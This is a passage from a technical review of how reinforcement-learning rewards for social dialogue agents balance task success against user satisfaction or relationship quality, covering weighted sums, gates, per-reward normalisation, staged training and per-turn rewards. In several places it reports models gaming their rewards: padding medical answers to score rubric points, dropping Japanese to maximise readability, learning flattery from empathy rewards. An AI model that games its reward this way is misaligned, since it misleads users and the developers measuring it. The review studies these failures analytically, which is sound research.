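The weights had roughly the expected effect, unlike in SOTOPIA-RL, where doubling a goal's weight lowered the score on that goal. Raising w from 0 to 0.6 increased the success rate by 10 percentage points and lowered interaction quality by 0.24 points. Raising w from 0.6 to its maximum added only 2 more percentage points and lowered quality by another 0.38 points. Ultes and Maier chose 0.6 as a good compromise.

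To see how the weights changed the agent's behaviour, the researchers tested the policies in 252 artificial situations that varied in how sure the agent was of the food, area and price range the user wanted. With a high weight on satisfaction, the agent often asked the user to confirm a preference ("You'd like Italian food, is that right?"), whereas with a high weight on success it tended to ask an open question in the same situations ("What kind of food would you like?"). It recommended restaurants in mostly the same situations either way, and the two extreme weightings led to the same action about 70% of the time.

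Ultes and Maier conclude that checking what the user meant increases satisfaction. This is plausible, but the program that estimated satisfaction took the agent's last action as an input, so it may have learned only that confirmations were common in bus calls that were going well. No people used the restaurant agent, and Ultes and Maier left a human evaluation for later.

### Credit for satisfaction only after success

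With a weighted sum, a pleasant conversation can earn a good reward even if it achieves nothing. Ultes and Maier therefore also tested a gated reward, in which satisfaction counts only if the task succeeds:

reward = success × [w × 20 + (1 − w) × 5 × (interaction quality − 1)] − number of turns

For example, compare a pleasant dialogue that fails (interaction quality 4) with a curt one that succeeds (interaction quality 2), each lasting seven turns:

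| Rule | Pleasant failure | Curt success |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, w = 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum, w = 0.6 | −1 | 7 |
| Gate, w = 0.2 | −7 | 1 |
| Gate, w = 0.6 | −7 | 7 |

When the two rewards are added, a pleasant dialogue that fails the task scores higher than a curt one that succeeds whenever w, the weight on task success, is below one third. With the gate, the successful dialogue scores higher at any weighting.

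In the experiment, the gated agent had higher interaction quality at all eleven weightings. With w at 0.6, the success rate stayed at 0.88 and interaction quality rose from 2.34 to 2.54. Although the gate takes away credit for satisfaction, Ultes and Maier suggest that it improved interaction quality because ignoring satisfaction in failed dialogues removed noise from the training signal.

The gate may not have caused the whole gain. When w is 1.0, satisfaction has no weight, and both formulas reduce to 20 points for success minus the number of turns. Yet interaction quality was 1.96 with the sum and 2.31 with the gate. Each policy learned all the weightings together, so training at other weightings may have affected the results at 1.0. The difference could also be due to chance, since the five gated policies ranged from 2.2 to 2.9 at a weighting of 0.6.

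A gate also has a drawback when the relationship matters in its own right, because every failed dialogue of a given length earns the same reward, however the agent treated the user. If all the restaurants are full, the agent has no incentive to apologise or suggest another evening, and the turn penalty encourages it to end the call quickly. But how the agent handles a failure may well determine whether the user calls again.

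### Different tasks need different weights

The method of training one policy for many weightings came from Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They balanced task success against dialogue length in six domains, including hotels, televisions and laptops. The usual reward at the time made a successful dialogue worth 20 turns. They used the curves for each domain to choose values from 14 turns for Cambridge restaurants to 47 for laptops. Users could specify three search criteria for a Cambridge restaurant and eleven for a laptop, so an agent selling laptops probably has to ask more questions before making a good suggestion.

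The new weights raised the success rate in five of the domains, most of all for laptops, from 44.6% to 54.6%, but for Cambridge restaurants it fell from 88.8% to 86.2%. When Ultes and colleagues checked this by training a separate policy for each weighting, the curve for that domain was different, so the shared policy had led them to choose the wrong weight. Ultes and Maier later used a shared policy in the same domain, so their curve may also be somewhat inaccurate.

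The best weights can also depend on the underlying language model. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a booking agent on a weighted sum of task success and the simulated user's sentiment. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, with the same procedure. Rewarding sentiment alone lowered the Llama agent's success rate from 54.7% to 49.0% but raised the Phi agent's from 47.5% to 49.8%.

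Adding sentiment to a success reward also affected the two models differently. Success rose slightly for both, from 56.9% to 58.0% for Llama and from 50.8% to 51.2% for Phi. Sentiment, scored from −1 to 1, rose from 0.339 to 0.352 for Llama but fell from 0.324 to 0.316 for Phi, even though the added reward was meant to raise it. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers need to set the weights more carefully for each model.

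Even well-chosen weights may not suit a whole conversation, and *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes weights that change from turn to turn. Fixed weights, whatever their values, also cannot produce some balances between two goals.

### Setting a threshold instead of a weight

People often find it easier to say how much of something is enough than how much it is worth. A restaurant company might want at least 88% of dialogues to succeed and, once that is met, as much satisfaction as possible. In Ultes and Maier's results for the summed reward, every weighting from 0.6 upwards meets this requirement. Of these, 0.6 gives the highest interaction quality, so the company would choose that weight.

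*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows the same relationship for helpfulness and harm. When the harm penalty was below a certain value, the chosen replies exceeded the harm limit. Above it, they met the limit but were less helpful than they needed to be.

An algorithm can also find the weight during training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used the objective

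main reward + Σ μᵢ × (scoreᵢ − thresholdᵢ)

Training updates the policy to increase this total and each weight μ to reduce it. If a score is below its threshold, its μ rises, so training concentrates on that score. Once the score exceeds the threshold, μ falls towards zero. *Safe RLHF* adjusts its penalty on harm in the same way.

Moskovitz and colleagues wanted to prevent over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched what the person had said, and another measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other automatic measures as a proxy for human judgement. As either reward increased, this average first rose and then fell.

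The researchers set their thresholds near the turning points and made staying close to the original model the main reward. In one version, μ could become negative, so training lowered a score that rose above its threshold. This version and the one with ordinary minimum thresholds both did better than training with fixed weights, even though the researchers allowed the same number of trial runs for choosing those weights. The version that allowed negative weights also held up better when training lasted three times as long.

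Developers still have to set thresholds carefully. Moving the thresholds 10% up or down made the results worse, and finding good ones required access to the measure that stood in for human judgement. For a social agent, developers would have to ask people for their judgements now and then during training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if developers using GRPO add up the rewards before normalising them, the weights interfere with one another, so raising one doesn't reliably have the intended effect.

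Thresholds of this kind also apply to averages, so an agent could meet a minimum average relationship score by being pleasant to most people and awful to a few. A gate applies to each conversation separately, so a good conversation can't make up for a bad one.

### Gates in recent dialogue agents

Gates have become popular in rewards for language models, largely because of problems with sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained small models to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of many criteria as the reward. One model's score on criteria of this type rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to earn points through easy additions, such as extra details, while omitting or burying the crucial advice.

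Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. Adding descriptions of serious failures that cancel a group's credit brought the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below where it started. A social agent could exploit a summed reward in much the same way, by giving compliments to make up for a missed booking.

The most informative comparison for dialogue comes from tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student about mathematics problems. The task score was the student's chance of solving the problem afterwards, from 0 to 1. Model judges also accepted or rejected each conversation based on whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was supportive, as a good teacher would be. The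 summed version subtracted λ from the task score of a rejected conversation, while the gated version gave it −λ regardless of the task score.

| Reward | Gain in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Sum, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Sum, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Sum, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Sum, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
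| Sum, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Gate, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% |

The gated tutor gave away about as few solutions as the summed tutor with the largest penalty, but its students improved much less, possibly because the gate discards useful information. With λ at 1 or more, the sum already gives every accepted conversation at least as much reward as any rejected one. The gate adds only the rule that all rejected conversations earn the same reward, so the tutor can't learn which of them taught the student more. However, the gated tutor did better when the tutors could plan privately before replying, with a gain of 20.5 points and 6.9% of solutions given away, compared with 17.0 points and 7.4% for the summed tutor with λ at 1.5. These results don't clearly favour either rule.

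Later tutors have used gates anyway. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a tutor that states something false or gives away the answer receives a fixed penalty, because the researchers didn't want to trade these failures against learning. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and set all of a tutor's scores to zero, including the one for emotional support, unless it completed the lesson. The tutor improved on most measures, but the researchers also changed several other parts of the training, so the gate's contribution is unclear. This gate has the same drawback as Ultes and Maier's, because a tutor gets no credit for kindness to a student who gives up halfway.

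The condition can also be something other than task success. *EchoChat* (2026) trains an agent for empathetic spoken conversation and scores its reasoning in three stages: recognising the speaker's emotion, working out their state of mind, and choosing how to support them. The agent earns credit for a stage only if it reaches a minimum score on the earlier ones, so if it mistakes anger for sadness, it can't earn points for a well-phrased plan to comfort the speaker.

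A strict cut-off works less well when success comes in degrees, because a seller who narrowly missed the target price would lose all credit for the relationship, while one who narrowly reached it would keep all of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) softens the rule a little by allowing one essential criterion to be only partly met.

Multiplying the scores is a more gradual alternative. If success is scored only as 0 or 1, this works like a gate, but if partial success counts, a seller who achieves 80% of the goal keeps 80% of the relationship credit. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared the two methods for training models to give good answers without unnecessary length. With a reward model's continuous scores, multiplication shortened the replies while preserving quality. Strict gates lowered quality and made the replies too short at every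 cut-off tested.

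## Why can a summed reward train one goal and neglect the other?

What an agent learns from a summed reward depends on both the weight on each goal and how much the agent's candidate replies differ on that goal. If sixteen replies to the same teammate differ widely in how much help they win but hardly at all in how the teammate feels afterwards, almost everything the agent learns will be about winning help.

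Each goal therefore has an effective weight, which is roughly its written weight times the standard deviation of its scores within the group of replies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how closely each reward tracks the advantage under GRPO. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group, their result amounts to

correlation with the advantage = (weight × standard deviation of the reward) / standard deviation of the total

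Suppose the task scores in a group have a standard deviation of 2, the relationship scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the weights are equal. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.995 with the task reward and 0.10 with the relationship reward. Multiplying the relationship weight by ten would balance the two, but only for groups with these spreads. The spreads differ between conversations and change as the agent learns, so no fixed weight keeps the rewards balanced.

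### Different totals, same signal

GRPO also loses information when it divides by the standard deviation of the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two replies and two goals, where a reply scores 1 for each goal it meets and 0 for each it misses. Suppose both replies cause offence, but only the second gets the teammate's help. Their totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (using the paper's version, which divides by the number of replies minus one), so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71.

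If the second reply both gets help and keeps the teammate's goodwill, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Training therefore reinforces a reply that meets both goals exactly as strongly as a reply that meets only one.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = w₁ × (task score − group mean) / group standard deviation + w₂ × (relationship score − group mean) / group standard deviation

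With both weights at 1, this restores the difference:

| Goals met by the two replies | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None, one | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| None, both | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One, both | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

A final step, not shown in the table, rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

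The problem arises in comparisons between groups. If a single group contains totals of 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives advantages of −1, 0 and 1, so the reply that met both goals still gets the most credit. GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction between replies either. Liu and colleagues describe three replies, two that meet only the first goal and one that meets only the second. All three totals are 1, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Liu and colleagues say it would under GDPO, but with equal weights each reply's two normalised scores also add up to zero.

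### When one reward varies more than the other

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect of unequal spreads when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and in the run they plotted, readability varied more. Training a Llama model on the plain sum raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing in Japanese, which let it avoid difficult Japanese words. One of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability. A model judge preferred this model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward before adding them, both scores rose slightly and the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

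The opposite problem arises when every reply in a group fails the task. The task scores are then all equal, so even a tiny side reward supplies all the variation. If s is the side reward and λ its weight, the weight cancels:

advantage = λ × (s − group mean) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − group mean) / standard deviation of s

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied agents that carried out household tasks in a text game and earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. At all three bonus weights, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended up completing at most 1% of their tasks because they settled into behaviour that made the next observation easy to predict. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents again succeeded about as often as agents without the bonus.

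A social agent could face the same conditions when none of its sampled replies persuades a stubborn partner. A friendliness bonus meant as a tie-breaker would then determine the whole update, and the agent might learn to be pleasant and stop asking. GDPO should limit this because it applies the weights after normalising. A friendliness weight of 0.01 would keep the advantages in such a group small compared with those in groups where some replies succeed.

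### Does normalising each reward first help?

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on software tool use, mathematics and programming, with additional rewards for correct formatting, short answers and code that runs without errors. None of the rewards concerned another person's attitude, so the results are only indirect evidence about relationships.

In tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, averaged over five runs. It formatted its answers correctly 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, which had worked for Wang's agents, produced no correctly formatted answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, another small model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO.

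Even with GDPO, however, changing a reward's weight did not reliably change the model's behavior. Keeping answers short was much easier to learn than getting them right, so with either method the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The weights had more predictable effects once only correct answers could earn the length reward. Pleasantries are probably easier to learn than persuasion, so an agent with a relationship reward might behave similarly.

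Other researchers have had mixed results. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with equal weights on accuracy and length:

| Method | Accuracy | Answers within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8% | 90.4% |
| Weighted sum | 39.0% | 96.4% |
| Each reward normalised, then added | 38.8% | 96.2% |
| GDPO (the same, plus the batch step) | 13.4% | 97.8% |
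| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% |

Here, normalising the rewards separately made almost no difference, and GDPO left the model much less accurate than before training. The cause may be a detail of the set-up rather than the batch step, the obvious candidate, because Liu and colleagues found that the batch step made training more stable. In tool calling, Jiang and colleagues found GDPO slightly more accurate than the weighted sum.

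DVAO multiplies each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, so rewards that vary more get more influence, which is the opposite of GDPO's approach. This also cancels the separate normalisation of each reward, so within a group DVAO ranks replies exactly as the plain sum does and only makes smaller updates. Its better results therefore can't come from balancing the goals more fairly within each group.

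Reports from other settings also disagree. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that training on either of two rewards alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's record of training runs, none of four GDPO variants beat a single gated reward.

### A sales agent trained in sequence

The closest evidence from dialogue comes from ByteDance, the company behind the Chinese video app Douyin. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, trained an agent that phones users about offers such as coupons and loans. It has to reason correctly about each customer's details, such as a credit limit or the interest on a loan, and it also has to sound natural. The table shows a model judge's scores, where higher is better and fidelity means staying true to the conversation:

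| Rewards used in training | Naturalness | Reasoning | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply quality only | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Reasoning and reply quality merged | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Reasoning, then reply quality | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 |

Merging the rewards produced better reasoning than the reply rewards alone, but less natural and less faithful replies. It also made training less stable. The standard deviation of reasoning accuracy was 0.073 with the merged reward, compared with 0.030 for training on reasoning alone.

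Li and colleagues address this by taking the reasoning reward out of the sum. In each batch, they first train the agent to recall customer details and do calculations, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then freeze a copy of the agent and train the original with a reward for reply quality and a KL penalty for moving away from the copy. The penalty protects the agent's reasoning during this second step. Because each batch includes both steps, neither goal goes untrained for long.

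Adjusting the weights among the reply rewards mattered as well as sequencing. The full method gives the most weight to whichever reply reward currently has the strongest effect on the model's parameters. Without this adjustment, naturalness fell to 0.97, a bigger drop than merging caused. The model that judged the results also supplied most of the training rewards, so some of the gains may reflect its particular biases. Human annotators rated the full method above three alternatives, but these did not include the merged version.

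In a 14-day live test, the agent increased sales conversions among the people it reached by 30.09% relative to the old system. A customer service version raised user satisfaction by 1.12%. But the old systems followed scripts or looked up stored answers, so these results don't establish that training in sequence caused the improvement. A caller can also sound natural and still leave the customer feeling pressured, and the researchers didn't report satisfaction for live sales calls, where pressure is more likely.

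### The seesaw effect

Another option is to train in longer stages. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* after noticing a "seesaw effect" between rubrics for following strict instructions and rubrics for creativity and empathy. When they trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters only on creativity and empathy, its scores fell by 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, two tests of following instructions. Training only on instructions lowered its score by 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence.

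These figures show what happens to a goal when training leaves it out. Huang and colleagues say that training on both kinds of task together "often reduced overall performance", but they give no numbers. They therefore trained the final model on instructions first, then on creative and social tasks. It gained 6.2 points on EQ-Bench3 and 4.5 on Collie and lost 1.9 on IFEval, so it kept most of its ability to follow instructions. Without a jointly trained model for comparison, it is unclear how much the staging helped, and the researchers call it a pragmatic measure rather than a definitive solution.

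Early stages that covered only a few abilities also made over-optimisation worse, because the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers responded with a filter that gives a score of zero to any answer that opens by praising the user's question or praises itself, which suggests that a reward for empathy can easily teach flattery.

### Alternating between goals

In staged training, the first goal may go unrewarded after its stage ends. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by returning to each goal repeatedly. Its method, ARL-RR, sorts the criteria in a rubric into five groups: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. It trains on one group at a time and switches after each pass through the data.

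On HealthBench, a collection of health questions with criteria from experts, alternating between criteria scored higher than a weighted average of all of them. The lead was between 0.011 and 0.026 at four model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.716 with alternating and 0.690 with the weighted average. The same judge supplied the rewards and the final scores in these tests, but alternating still led by 0.66 to 0.63 when a much smaller model supplied the rewards. Each training step also took 120 seconds instead of 260, because the judge had fewer criteria to read.

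Lan and colleagues explain the improvement by a loss of variance. When scores on several goals vary partly independently, highs on one tend to offset lows on another, so their average varies less. If M equally weighted groups of criteria each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two is below ρ, then

variance of the average < σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

With five groups and ρ at 0.25, the average has less than 40% of the variance of a single group. In their data, the weighted average had a variance of 0.10, and the separate groups had variances between 0.16 and 0.20. They argue that the smaller differences make good replies harder to distinguish from mediocre ones during training.

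This explanation is not convincing for GRPO, the algorithm used in the main experiments. GRPO divides reward differences within a group of sampled responses by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking them all by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. The bound also assumes that every set of criteria has equal variance. If uncorrelated task and relationship scores have variances of 4 and 0.04, their average has a variance of 1.01, far more than the relationship score's 0.04. Perhaps alternating works because the judge is more accurate with fewer criteria, or because the agent learns more easily from one kind of feedback at a time, but the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

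The order of the groups mattered about as much as the alternation. The researchers chose each next group by training briefly on all five and keeping the one that worked best. When these trials used 20% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.738, compared with an average of 0.712 for random fixed orders. The search used every group equally often, so only the order differed. But five trials on a fifth of the data use as much computing power as a full pass, so the search roughly doubles the computing power needed for training.

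### Which remedy suits a task and a relationship?

Normalising each reward separately is the simplest remedy, because it changes only the formula for the advantage. But it magnifies small differences in the scores that would have little influence in a plain sum, whether or not those differences are real. If the relationship scores in a group run only from 0.9 to 1.1 and the judge can't reliably tell these apart, half of the training signal is noise when the rewards have equal weights. This is a particular concern for relationship scores, which GPT-4 judged less reliably than goal scores in SOTOPIA.

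Training in sequence relies on the agent keeping what it learned earlier. A KL penalty helps with this, but a strong one may prevent the agent from improving on the later goal. Training in sequence seems best suited to skills the agent can practise separately. For example, an agent could learn to calculate interest before learning to explain it politely.

Alternating between the two rewards makes a stronger assumption, because a single reply usually affects both the task and the relationship. Nothing discourages the agent from bullying the teammate into helping while it trains on the task, or from giving up at the first refusal while it trains on the relationship. A summed reward at least counts both effects in the same update. Switching more often might reduce this problem, but Lan and colleagues switched only after a full pass through the data.

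Nobody appears to have published a test of these remedies on separate goal and relationship rewards. In customer service, *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (2026) gives one reward to an agent that chooses the strategy, another to an agent that writes the reply, and a joint reward to both, but the reply-writing agent's own reward covers quality and compliance rather than the customer's attitude. SOTOPIA-RL rescales the goal and relationship labels to the same range across the whole dataset, but their spread may still differ among replies to a particular conversation, so one of the two could dominate the training.

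## Should the balance change in the course of a conversation?

Most of the rewards described so far weigh the two goals the same way at every turn. But an agent that needs a teammate's help might do better to build goodwill first, then make its request, then thank the teammate or accept a refusal gracefully. Training an agent to do this is difficult because the results that matter most appear only at the end, which creates what researchers call the credit assignment problem. If a ten-turn conversation goes badly, the final scores don't show whether the problem was a cold opening or a clumsy request at the seventh turn.

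### Dividing one rating among many turns

One solution is to have a language model divide a conversation's final rating among its utterances. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition*, using recorded video conversations between people that averaged 31 minutes and 159 turns. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. A language model read each transcript along with one person's rating, then scored the other speaker's utterances so that the scores added up to that rating. Remarks that seemed to hurt could get negative scores. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these scores and used it to train a dialogue agent with PPO.

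In a second version, the language model also received written descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice during each utterance. The reward model still used only text, so the finished agent didn't need a camera. Both versions did better in human evaluations than earlier ways of dividing a rating, and the second improved most on emotional and social measures.

An advantage of this method is that the rating comes from a participant in the conversation, not an observer. However, because the scores must add up to the rating, the same remark tends to get a lower score in a longer conversation. A rating of 8 averages 1 per utterance over eight utterances, but 0.1 over eighty. SOTOPIA-RL avoids this because its shares of credit need not add up to 1. Dividing a single rating also does not settle how to balance it against task success.

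### SocialRL: six scores for every turn

SocialRL, the method of Wang and colleagues, scores each turn directly. After every reply from the agent, a language model assesses it on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Moves the agent towards its own goal |
| Strategic positioning | Uses a suitable tactic, such as holding firm or making an offer |
| Relational attunement | Handles the other person's feelings and dignity well |
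| Persona consistency | Fits the character the agent is playing |
| Contextual coherence | Follows naturally from the conversation |
| Turn quality | Is concise and natural, without stalling or closing too early |

For each dimension, the model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for that particular turn. The dimension's score is the share of criteria the reply passes, and the turn reward is a weighted sum:

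turn reward = Σ weight × share of criteria passed

The same model classifies the conversation as early, middle or late stage and sets the weights accordingly. Coherence, persona and rapport get the most weight early on, and goal progress and strategy get the most in the middle. Towards the end, the weights balance closing the matter against preserving the relationship.

A simpler schedule, which the researchers set by hand for comparison, illustrates the effect of changing the weights. Its weight on relational attunement falls from 0.30 to 0.20 to 0.10 over the three stages, while its weight on goal advancement rises from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30. Suppose one reply is warm but makes no progress, and another makes progress but is tactless. Each passes half the criteria for strategy and all those for the last three dimensions. Their turn rewards would be:

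| Reply | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, no progress | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Tactless, makes progress | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

SocialRL multiplies each turn reward by 0.3 and adds an outcome reward for success at the final turn. The turn rewards can still outweigh the outcome reward, because they can total 3 over ten turns, while the outcome reward is either 0 or 1.

This also gives the agent a reason to keep talking. Later rewards count 5% less per turn, so delaying a success by one turn loses the agent about 0.05, but the extra turn can earn it up to 0.285. The turn-quality criteria discourage stalling, though perhaps not enough to cancel this incentive. Wang and colleagues don't report whether training made conversations longer.

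### How later results reach earlier turns

SocialRL trains on whole conversations with PPO, whose value network predicts the reward still to come. At each turn, the algorithm calculates how far events departed from that prediction:

surprise = reward for the turn + 0.95 × new prediction − old prediction

For example, suppose the network predicts a future reward of 1.0. The agent then makes a tactful request that earns 0.2, the teammate responds warmly, and the prediction rises to 1.2, or 1.14 after discounting. The surprise is 0.2 + 1.14 − 1.0 = 0.34, so the request gets credit before anyone knows how the conversation will end.

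A turn's advantage is its own surprise plus the surprises of later turns, each weighted about 10% less than the one before. A surprise at the tenth turn therefore adds about 40% of its size to the first turn's advantage. An opening that builds goodwill can get credit for an agreement much later, if the training data contain enough examples for the network to learn the connection.

### What the ablations show

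Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing or replacing them one at a time. For each version, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and had it talk to GPT-5.5 in 259 test scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, a set built from synthetic dialogues. A model judge counted a goal as achieved only if the transcript contained clear evidence, such as a firm commitment from the partner. It also scored the change in the partner's attitude to the agent on a scale from −1 to 1.

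| Version | Goal success | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Full SocialRL | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Without persona consistency | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Without contextual coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| Without turn quality | 63.1% | 0.481 |
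| Without any turn rewards | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Equal weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Hand-set schedule | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| Best constant weights | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| GRPO instead of PPO | 53.4% | 0.436 |

The turn rewards were essential, since training on the outcome alone hardly changed the agent. The score for relational attunement also worked as intended. When trained without it, the agent still achieved many more of its goals than before training, but its partners felt less warmly toward it than toward the untrained model.

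The evidence for changing the weights during a conversation is weaker. The best constant weights produced 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points that full SocialRL added to goal success. The remaining 2.4 points equal about six of the 259 scenarios. The researchers repeated each test five times but don't report repeating the training, so another training run might have given a different gap.

Changing the weights seems to have mattered more for the relationship. Constant weights raised relationship change by only 0.010, compared with 0.029 for the hand-set schedule and 0.058 for full SocialRL. Full SocialRL may have done better than the schedule because it adapts to each conversation. But the two also differ at the end of a conversation, when the schedule put the most weight on the goal and full SocialRL is meant to protect the relationship as well.

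Another concern is that SocialRL's judge is given the reply before it writes the criteria and sets the weights. It could inadvertently favor the reply by choosing criteria that the reply already meets.

The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the turn rewards. With the same reward, GRPO barely improved goal success and made the relationship slightly worse. This fits the researchers' argument for PPO, that a group average is a poor guide to what any one conversation could still achieve.

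### Speeding up a slow board game

One SOTOPIA-π scenario shows what the training changed. The agent plays Ethan, who has to get his friend Benjamin to take his turns faster in a board game without offending him. GPT-5.5 plays Benjamin, who begins by admitting that he overthinks his moves.

The untrained agent tells Benjamin to take his time. Benjamin then proposes a one-minute limit for himself, and Ethan agrees. The judge gave Ethan 0 for the goal, because the solution came from Benjamin, and 0.6 for the relationship.

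In the trained agent's conversation, Benjamin invites the others to call a timer if he stalls again. Ethan suggests setting one for the next turn, Benjamin asks for ninety seconds, and Ethan agrees as long as there are "no deep dives". Benjamin later asks for a nudge if he slows down again. This time Ethan scored 1 for the goal and, as before, 0.6 for the relationship.

Wang and colleagues present this as progress without harm to the relationship, and the trained agent does take more initiative. But Benjamin was the first to mention a timer in this conversation too, and the untrained agent's game had the shorter time limit. The jump from 0 to 1 depends largely on whom the judge credited with the solution.

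### Gains with some partners, concessions to others

SocialRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal success from 42.3% to 52.3% and its relationship change from 0.311 to 0.358, averaged over four partners. The three other trained models also improved on both measures.

Wang and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B with SOTOPIA-RL's method. Its goal success rose to 48.6%, but its relationship change fell to 0.260. Relationship change fell most with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen partner (from 0.321 to 0.178) and rose slightly with another copy of Qwen2.5-7B as the partner. SOTOPIA-RL's own tests, which showed a clear improvement in the relationship, used a similar 7-billion-parameter partner, so the method's effect on the relationship may depend on the partner. The scenarios also matter, since the retrained agent had a better average relationship score than the untrained model on SOTOPIA's original 90 scenarios.

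SocialRL has the opposite problem in some conversations. Wang and colleagues list over-compromise, or giving too much away, among its remaining failures, and suggest setting a minimum for the goal. Their results on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, with GPT-5.5 as the partner, show how this might look in the scores:

| Model | Goal before and after (0 to 10) | Relationship before and after (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
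| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.18, 5.54 | 2.49, 2.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58, 5.94 | −0.07, 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.71, 6.77 | 1.99, 2.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.05, 6.22 | −0.12, 0.39 |

After training, Qwen3 and Gemma improved in relationship quality but declined in task success, while Qwen2.5 did the opposite. The three models reached different balances even though they were trained with the same reward and the same changing weights.

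### Learning the priorities from people

SocialRL's designers chose which goal should come first at each stage. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, instead learned the priorities from human preferences. Their method, CARE, trains agents to give emotional support and scores their replies on understanding the user's situation, responding to the user's feelings and helping the user move forward. It has no separate reward for completing a task.

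For each turn, a separate model writes a rubric with a weight and a set of criteria for each of the three dimensions. This model first learned from 1,500 example rubrics. It then trained on 2,800 pairs of replies, earning a higher reward when its rubric favoured the reply people preferred. Unlike SocialRL's judge, it receives only the conversation so far, and the same rubric applies to all candidate replies, so it can't tailor the criteria to a particular reply.

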